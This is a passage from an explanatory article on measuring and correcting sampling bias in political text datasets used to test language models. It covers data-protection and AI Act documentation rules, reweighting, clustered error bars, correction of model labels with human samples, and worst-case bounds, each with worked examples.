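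Consent is documented least well in datasets scraped from the internet, which is how most political datasets are collected. *TEDI* (Hutiri, Cimpoi and colleagues, 2025) examined 114 datasets that contain human voices. Few documented consent or privacy measures, and the scraped datasets were less likely to address ethical questions than those collected directly from people or through crowdsourcing.

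### What the law requires

The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, prohibits processing personal data that reveals political opinions unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent, data that people have manifestly made public themselves, or scientific research under laws with suitable safeguards. Anyone who plans to process such data on a large scale must first carry out a data protection impact assessment. It covers the purpose of the processing and the risks to people, but not whether the sample represents a population.

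The EU's AI Act comes closer to requiring a sampling record. Article 10 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to manage how they collect and prepare training, validation and test data, to examine the data for biases and gaps, and to make sure it is sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. Annex IV requires technical documentation that includes the main characteristics of the test data. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU moved to postpone them.

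Few political text classifiers would count as high-risk under the EU AI Act. The Act's high-risk list includes systems intended to influence an election or how people vote, but not campaign-organising tools whose output voters don't see directly. A research tool that sorts speeches by party would not normally be on the list.

Article 53 and Annex XI of the EU AI Act separately require providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, to document, where applicable, the origin and main characteristics of their training, testing and validation data and how they selected it. Providers must give this documentation to the authorities on request but need not publish it. Most models under free and open-source licences are exempt unless they pose systemic risk. The Act places no such duty on a university group that only publishes a benchmark.

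*Studying AI Act Mentions* concludes from earlier audits that much of the information the AI Act requires is missing or incomplete on Hugging Face. This is weak evidence of non-compliance, because most of those audits took place before the Act applied and providers may keep the required documents elsewhere.

US procurement guidance from December 2025 tells federal agencies to ask language model vendors for documents such as model, system or data cards. The guidance implements an executive order that requires the models agencies buy to be ideologically neutral. A vendor could supply such a card without explaining how it chose the prompts for its political tests.

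## Correcting a skewed sample and bounding what remains

Once a sampling record shows which kinds of text a dataset over-represents, researchers can reweight the results to match the target population. They can also correct labels with a small amount of human work. Neither method helps with texts that differ from everything in the sample, so for those, researchers can only calculate how wrong the result might be.

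### Weighting classes to their known shares

Post-stratification means reweighting results by class so that the sample matches known population shares. For each party, researchers divide the texts into classes and compute

corrected average = Σₖ Wₖ × mₖ

Here Wₖ is class k's share of the party's texts in the target population, and mₖ is the model's average score on the sampled texts in that class. A plain average uses the same scores but weights each class by its share of the sample.

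Suppose researchers test a model on posts by supporters of two parties, and the platform's counts show how many original posts and replies each side wrote.

| Texts | Share of party's sample | Share of all the party's posts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party A, original posts | 75% | 50% | 90% |
| Party A, replies | 25% | 50% | 74% |
| Party B, original posts | 40% | 30% | 88% |
| Party B, replies | 60% | 70% | 76% |

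The plain averages are 86.0% for party A and 80.8% for party B, a gap of 5.2 points. Weighted by the true shares, they are 82.0% and 79.6%, a gap of 2.4 points. More than half of the measured gap came from sampling too many original posts, especially party A's.

Part of the remaining gap exists because party B's supporters really write more replies. Post-stratification keeps this difference because it matches each party's sample to that party's own mix. Length stratification removes such differences by giving all parties the same mix.

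The method works only if every class appears in the sample. If the researchers had no replies by party A, they would have no score for half of its posts, and the model's average accuracy on that party could be anywhere from 45 to 95%. They could merge replies with original posts to get a single number, but this assumes that the model does equally well on both, and in the table its accuracy on the two differs by 16 points.

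The sampled texts in each class must also resemble the missing ones. Suppose the platform had deleted many of party B's replies, mostly open insults that the model would have classified easily, and that accuracy on all replies would have been 84% instead of 76%. Party B's true average would then be 85.2%. The plain average would be 4.4 points too low and the corrected one 5.6 points too low, because the correction gives more weight to the class that lost the most texts. Pollsters who weight respondents by age or education also assume that the respondents in each group resemble the people who didn't respond. *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error* (Dominitz and Manski, 2024) cites earlier work showing that weighting can increase the bias when nothing is known about the people who didn't respond.

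Narrower classes make it more plausible that sampled and missing texts are alike, but they leave more classes empty or nearly empty. Unequal weights also reduce precision. In the example, each of party A's replies counts three times as much as an original post. A standard formula from the survey statistician Leslie Kish implies that 1,000 of the party's posts would then be about as informative as 750 equally weighted ones. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) points out that Kish's figure reflects only the variation in the weights, not any remaining selection bias.

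*Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* used weighting to estimate what Americans could see on the platform. The researchers recruited 1,115 users through an online survey company and recorded which public pages and groups they followed. Women were over-represented and people aged 18 to 24 under-represented, so the researchers weighted the users by age, gender and ethnicity. They describe the results as representative. The weights support this for those three characteristics, but they would not correct for differences in education or interest in politics, which may exist between people who agree to share this data and others of the same age, gender and ethnicity.

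### Many texts by one speaker

The Facebook dataset contains 193 million posts, but comparisons between people depend on only 1,115 users. Most collections of political text have a similar structure. A model that misreads one of a senator's sarcastic posts will probably misread others, so 40 posts by that senator contain less information than one post each by 40 senators. The usual standard error treats all posts as independent, so it is too small.

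Clustered standard errors allow for this. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends them for any test whose questions come in related groups. For a large dataset, the calculation is approximately

clustered standard error = √(Σ_c D_c²) / n

where n is the number of texts and D_c is the sum, over all texts by speaker c, of each text's score minus the overall average. If a speaker's scores vary independently, their deviations from the average mostly cancel and D_c stays small. If the model does consistently well or badly on that speaker, they add up.

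Suppose that 50 politicians wrote 40 posts each, that the model is right on 80% of the posts, and that scores for two posts by the same politician have a correlation of 0.1. The usual standard error is 0.9 percentage points. Clustering multiplies the variance by 1 + (40 − 1) × 0.1, or 4.9, which raises the standard error to 2.0 points. The 2,000 posts therefore give about as much precision as 400 independent ones. If five of the politicians wrote 40% of the posts and the others shared the rest equally, that number would fall to about 225.

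Accounting for clustering can change the conclusion about a party gap. If two such parties differ by five points, the usual calculation puts the gap four standard errors from zero, which looks conclusive. Once clustering is included, the gap is less than two standard errors from zero, and chance becomes a reasonable explanation.

Adjustments of this size occur on real tests. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found a clustered standard error three times the usual one. On MGSM, which has the same mathematics questions in many languages, the clustered error was almost twice the usual one. The European Parliament sentences that Lerner and Yvon used in 21 languages have the same structure as MGSM, since all versions of a sentence share a speaker and a subject.

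Clustering by speaker requires many speakers, because with only a handful, even the clustered standard error tends to be too small. If one leader represents each party, researchers cannot separate the party's effect from the leader's. Many researchers omit error bars. According to *evalci* (2026), which presents software for clustered and paired comparisons, the literature has largely reported scores as if they were exact.

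### Correcting a model's labels with a small human sample

Neither kind of error bar accounts for wrong labels. In many political evaluations, a second model labels the texts, for instance by classifying posts as abusive or answers as taking a side. If this model makes more mistakes on one party's texts, or mistakes in a different direction, it can create a false gap between the parties.

Researchers can correct the average if people label a random sample of the same texts:

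corrected average = average model label on all texts + average of (human label − model label) on the random sample

Suppose a model labels 10,000 posts from each party and flags 14% of party A's as abusive and 20% of party B's. People then check 400 random posts from each. For party A, the model wrongly flagged 8 posts and missed 12, so the corrected share is 14% + (12 − 8)/400, or 15%. For party B, it wrongly flagged 24 and missed 8, so the corrected share is 20% + (8 − 24)/400, or 16%. The correction reduces the gap between the parties from six percentage points to one.

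The corrected gap has a standard error of 1.8 points. With the human labels alone, the standard error would be 2.6 points, and people would have to check about 800 posts per party to reduce it to 1.8. Although the model's labels were misleading on their own, adding them to the human labels cuts the number of posts people have to check by about half.

This estimator is a form of prediction-powered inference. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues showed in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) that the resulting confidence intervals are valid without any assumption about how the labelling model works. A later version multiplies the model's labels by a weight λ in both parts of the formula, so setting λ to zero ignores the model. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, and that a suitable choice makes it at least as precise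 as an estimate from the human labels alone.

Researchers may want people to check some kinds of text more often, such as posts that the model flagged. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, allow this in a related method, design-based supervised learning. It gives every text a corrected label:

corrected label = g + (R / π) × (Y − g)

Here g is a prediction of the human label from the model's label and other information, Y is the human label, and π is the probability that the researchers chose the text for checking. R is 1 if people checked the text and 0 otherwise, so an unchecked text keeps its prediction. If π is 0.04, the error on a checked text counts 25 times, because that text stands for itself and 24 unchecked texts. Researchers can then use the corrected labels in a regression, for example on party, chamber and ideology.

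Egami and colleagues show that even highly accurate labels need this correction. In a simulation with labels that were 90% accurate, 95% confidence intervals computed without the correction contained the true value only 40% of the time. They also estimated the share of each category in 17 labelled datasets, using 100 human labels each time. On a misinformation dataset, where the labelling model was 78% accurate, the estimate from its labels alone was off by 9 points. The corrected estimate had almost no bias, and its typical error was 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 for the human labels alone. On a toxicity dataset, where the model was only 57% accurate, the correction removed a bias of 35 points but was barely more precise than the human labels alone, at 4.9 points against 5.0. A poor labelling model therefore doesn't make the corrected estimate worse, but it saves little human labelling.

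These methods need a random sample in which every text had a known, nonzero chance of selection. Examples that researchers picked by hand do not qualify. In the Facebook study, researchers chose 250 political and 250 non-political posts, found that Llama classified 97% of them correctly, and then used it to label about 187 million posts. Accuracy on the full collection could be lower, because people who pick examples by hand may avoid borderline posts. Checking 500 random posts would have taken about as much work and allowed a correction.

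The guarantee is also partly theoretical. Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates*, compared the two methods with few expert labels and found a trade-off between bias and variance. Neither method is therefore likely to be best for every dataset when human labels are limited.

The human labels may be wrong too. Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, address the common case where two people label each sampled text and an expert reviews only some of them. They use the expert's decisions to correct the human labels, then use the corrected human labels to correct the model's. In their experiments, this reduced the typical error by 10 to 17% compared with using only the reviewed texts, provided the unreviewed labels contained useful information.

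The expert must also review some texts on which the two annotators agree, chosen at random with a known probability. This matters particularly for political texts, because two annotators from the same side can agree and both be unfair to the other side. As Chew and Williams acknowledge, the final estimate describes what the expert would have decided. If the expert leans to one side, the correction moves the results towards the expert's view.

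Egami and colleagues exclude cases in which texts from the target population are unavailable for labelling. Posts that have disappeared cannot be labelled, so even perfect labels for the remaining texts do not correct the bias from the missing ones.

### How much information a biased sample contains

Meng's formula for the error of a sample average shows how much this bias matters:

error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

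As before, f is the sampled fraction, σ the standard deviation and ρ the correlation between a text's score and its presence in the sample. A random sample of n texts from a large population has a typical error of σ/√n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the size of the random sample that would be equally accurate:

effective sample size ≈ f / ((1 − f) × ρ²)

With f = 0.01 and ρ = 0.005, the values for the 2.3 million American voters, the effective sample size is 0.01 / (0.99 × 0.000025), or about 404. A researcher who treated those voters as a random sample would report a standard error of about 0.03 points, while the actual error would be about 76 times as large. The formula does not include population size, so 1% of a larger population would contain no more information at the same correlation. Meng also shows that if the correlation is 0.05, half of the population provides only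 as much information as 400 random draws.

*The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) found this pattern in a large survey before the 2024 US presidential election. The error in Donald Trump's share was within the usual margin in states with small samples, such as Vermont and Wyoming, but exceeded ten standard errors in the states with the largest samples, such as California and Texas. The error in Kamala Harris's share also exceeded the margin in some large states, but in fewer of them and by less.

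The correlations in text datasets can be much higher than 0.005. In the earlier example, a party wrote 1,000 posts and lost 200 of its 300 abusive ones to suspensions, which raised the model's measured accuracy from 74% to 77.5%. Solving Meng's formula for ρ gives 0.16, so the remaining 800 posts estimate the model's accuracy about as well as 157 random ones would.

Researchers can calculate ρ here only because the example supplies the accuracy on the deleted posts. Meng suggests estimating the correlation where the truth later becomes known, as after an election, and using it as a guide to similar cases. Researchers with an archive of posts from before the deletions could do this for a language model. They would run the model on the whole archive, measure how its accuracy relates to whether a post survived, and apply that figure to collections without an archive.

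Weighting can reduce ρ, but it also makes estimates less precise, as in the example of original posts and replies. Meng finds that when researchers have to estimate the weights, weighting rarely brings ρ in a large population down to the level of a random sample.

Errors in the estimates for two parties cancel out of the gap between them if they are equal. *Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to criticism of the large Facebook survey on Covid vaccination, makes a related argument. It accepts that the survey overestimated vaccination but argues that its purpose was to detect changes quickly and locally, and that ρ does not show whether a survey is suitable for that. Similarly, a skewed set of political texts can still show whether a new model is better than the old one if the skew affects both equally. Equal errors are harder to assume for two parties, because platforms, keyword filters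 and parliaments often select their texts differently.

### The widest possible range

If nobody can estimate ρ, researchers can still calculate worst-case bounds, which are the lowest and highest values a result could take given everything the sample does not show. The economist Charles Manski has developed this approach since 1989. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, starts from a simple identity. Applied to a model's accuracy on one party's texts, it is

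overall accuracy = coverage × accuracy on seen texts + (1 − coverage) × accuracy on unseen texts

The data provide every term on the right-hand side except the accuracy on unseen texts, which must be between 0 and 1. The resulting range is therefore as wide as the share of unseen texts.

Suppose a dataset covers 80% of party L's texts and 60% of party R's, and the model's accuracy on those texts is 0.90 for party L and 0.85 for party R.

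- Party L: from 0.8 × 0.90 = 0.72 to 0.72 + 0.20 = 0.92
- Party R: from 0.6 × 0.85 = 0.51 to 0.51 + 0.40 = 0.91

The gap is smallest when party L is at its lowest value and party R at its highest, which gives 0.72 − 0.91 = −0.19. It is largest when party L is at its highest and party R at its lowest, which gives 0.92 − 0.51 = 0.41. The measured gap of 0.05 in favour of party L is therefore compatible with anything from a 19-point lead for party R to a 41-point lead for party L.

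No valid method can give a narrower range without more information or assumptions, as *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) shows for averages in general. The range does not account for sampling error. If each party's measured accuracy has a clustered standard error of two points, a cautious researcher would extend the range by about four points at each end.

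Assumptions about the unseen texts narrow the range.

| Accuracy on unseen texts | Lowest gap (L − R) | Highest gap (L − R) |
|---|---|---|
| Anything from 0 to 1 | −0.19 | 0.41 |
| Within 15 points of seen texts | −0.04 | 0.13 |
| Up to 15 points lower than on seen texts, never higher | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| Same as on seen texts | 0.05 | 0.05 |

In the second row, accuracy on unseen texts is between 0.75 and 1 for party L (the upper bound would be 1.05, but accuracy cannot exceed 1) and between 0.70 and 1 for party R. Overall accuracy is then between 0.87 and 0.92 for party L and between 0.79 and 0.91 for party R. In the last row, texts are assumed to be missing at random. Researchers make this assumption implicitly whenever they report the measured gap as the gap for the whole population.

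A model choosing between two parties can be right less than half the time on one party's unseen texts, so it would be a mistake to assume at least 50% accuracy for each party. For example, a model that answers "party L" whenever it is unsure could be right for nearly all of party L's unseen texts and almost none of party R's.

Researchers can narrow the range more safely if they know why texts are missing. *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification* (2016) does this for HIV tests in Malawi. Some results were missing because of careless data collection, which was unrelated to people's HIV status. Suppose half of each party's unseen texts went missing because a server failed at random times. The researchers can then ignore those losses and calculate the bounds from the remaining texts, which raises coverage to 89% for party L and 75% for party R. The gap now lies between −0.09 and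 0.27, without any assumption about the texts that went missing for other reasons.

### Where a limit can come from

The conclusion about parties L and R depends heavily on how different the unseen texts may be, so that limit needs evidence. Before looking for any, researchers can calculate how large a difference the sign of the gap could withstand. If accuracy on unseen texts may differ from accuracy on seen ones by up to d in either direction, the sign is certain as long as

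d < measured gap / (unseen share of party L + unseen share of party R)

In the example, this is 0.05 / (0.2 + 0.4), or about 8.3 points. Varying an assumption to find where the conclusion changes is a form of sensitivity analysis, and it means the researcher doesn't have to choose a limit for the reader. Readers who believe that unseen texts differ by less than 8.3 points can accept that the model does better on party L. Otherwise, they can treat the question as open.

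The threshold falls as coverage falls. If a dataset covers hardly any of the target population, as when politicians stand in for citizens, the unseen shares are both close to 1 and the threshold is about half of the measured gap. A five-point gap between Republican and Democratic politicians would establish the sign of the gap among citizens only if accuracy on citizens' texts was within about 2.5 points of accuracy on politicians' texts.

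The most direct evidence for a limit comes from measured transfer losses, which are drops in a model's score on new kinds of text. Volf and Simko's two main models lost 9 and 21 points of F1 on left-out datasets, accuracy in Cohen and Ruths's study was 16 points lower for modest users than for self-declared partisans, and BERT lost 43 points on held-out outlets. All these losses exceed 8.3 points, so a researcher who used any of them as the limit could not be certain which party the model works better for.

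Such figures are only a rough guide. The unseen texts in a dataset with 80% coverage may resemble the seen ones more than two separate datasets resemble each other, which would make the published losses too pessimistic. An average loss can also be too optimistic, because the limit has to hold for the particular texts that are missing. Volf and Simko's larger model, for example, did far worse on some left-out datasets than on others. The loss should also be measured between texts that differ in a similar way, so a limit for missing replies should use a loss between posts and replies, not one between newspapers.

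Researchers can measure a more relevant loss of accuracy on their own data. They might set aside the least active fifth of each party's speakers and compare accuracy on that group with accuracy on the rest. If people who post rarely are also the most likely to be missing from the dataset, the difference indicates how accuracy might change on the missing texts. The loss has to be calculated separately for each party, which few published studies have done. A loss of ten points in both parties would leave the gap between them unchanged, while a loss of 20 in one and none in the other would shift it by 20 points.

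In most of these comparisons, the model did worse on the less familiar or less engaged writers. If a researcher assumes on this basis that unseen texts are never easier than seen ones, the lowest possible gap in the example is 0.05 − 0.2 × d, and party L's lead is certain for any loss below 25 points. Dominitz and Manski use the same kind of one-sided assumption for polls in which supporters of the trailing candidate may be less willing to respond. The assumption can fail for political texts, for instance when a platform has deleted openly partisan insults that a classifier would have recognised easily.

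### When the range is too wide to decide

The most common objection to worst-case bounds is that they are valid but useless. The statistician William Cochran helped propose a similar calculation for surveys in 1954 and later judged its values too large to be useful. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) makes the same complaint about bounds on treatment effects, which often include zero.

Dominitz and Manski give an extreme example from a *New York Times*/Siena College poll in the summer of 2024, in which 1,532 people responded out of more than 113,000 whom the pollsters tried to reach. Among respondents who named one of the two main candidates, 54.4% supported Trump, with a conventional margin of error of 2.5 points. Without any assumption about the 98.6% who did not respond, the estimate becomes 50.1%, plus or minus 49.3 points. Taken literally, that range is almost uninformative,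 but most people would agree that the poll contains some information about the election.

Manski replies that the range is wide because data are missing, and that anyone who narrows it should have to defend the assumption they used. Stronger assumptions give stronger but less credible conclusions. Dominitz and Manski show how far modest assumptions narrow the range for the poll. If support for Trump among non-respondents was between 30 and 70%, the uncertainty falls from plus or minus 49.3 points to plus or minus 19.7. If it was no higher than among respondents and at most 10 points lower, the estimate is 49.5%, plus or minus 5.1 points. Trump's lead in the poll therefore depended on what readers believed about the people who never answered.

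This is a good reason to report the bounds, but they are still uninformative when coverage is very low. For a benchmark of politicians' tweets that claims to describe all Americans, the assumption-free range would be almost as wide as it would be with no data. A claim about a smaller population would be better supported, because the same tweets may cover nearly everything that members of Congress posted from their official accounts, and the bounds for that population would be narrow.

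Even wide bounds can be enough to answer a question. *Testing for Restricted Stochastic Dominance under Survey Nonresponse with Panel Data* (2024) makes this point about comparisons of poverty. Suppose a dataset covers 90% of each party's texts, and the model's accuracy on them is 0.95 for one party and 0.70 for the other. The gap across all texts could be anywhere from 0.125 to 0.325, so the model does better on the first party whatever the unseen texts contain.

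Someone may have to act even when the sign of the gap is uncertain. For such cases, Manski recommends the minimax-regret rule, which is to choose the action with the smallest worst-case shortfall from the best action in hindsight. Suppose a company can improve its model for only one party's texts, and the loss from helping the wrong party equals the size of the gap. With the 15-point limit, the gap between parties L and R lies between −0.04 and 0.13. The company could lose at most 4 points by helping party R and as much as 13 by helping party L, so under this rule it would help party R.

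The rule's recommendation depends on the extremes of the range, however unlikely they are. It can also favour the party about which less is known. If the model's measured accuracy were 0.90 for both parties, with the same coverage and no assumption about unseen texts, the gap would lie between −0.22 and 0.38, and the rule would still recommend helping party R. This is because accuracy on unseen texts could be much further below 0.90 than above it, and party R has twice as many unseen texts. A company might well want this caution, but it shouldn't present the result as evidence that the model treats party R worse.

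The bounds are often most useful for deciding which texts to collect next. Party R's unseen texts account for 40 of the 60 points between the bounds of −0.19 and 0.41. Suppose the researchers obtain a random sample of 200 of these texts and the model is right for 75% of them. Party R's overall accuracy is then about 0.51 + 0.4 × 0.75, or 0.81, with an additional sampling error of about one point. If the model's accuracy on party L's unseen texts is within 15 points of its accuracy on the seen ones, the gap is now between 0.06 and 0.11. The 200 texts would therefore establish the sign of the gap, which no number of additional texts from the original sources could do.
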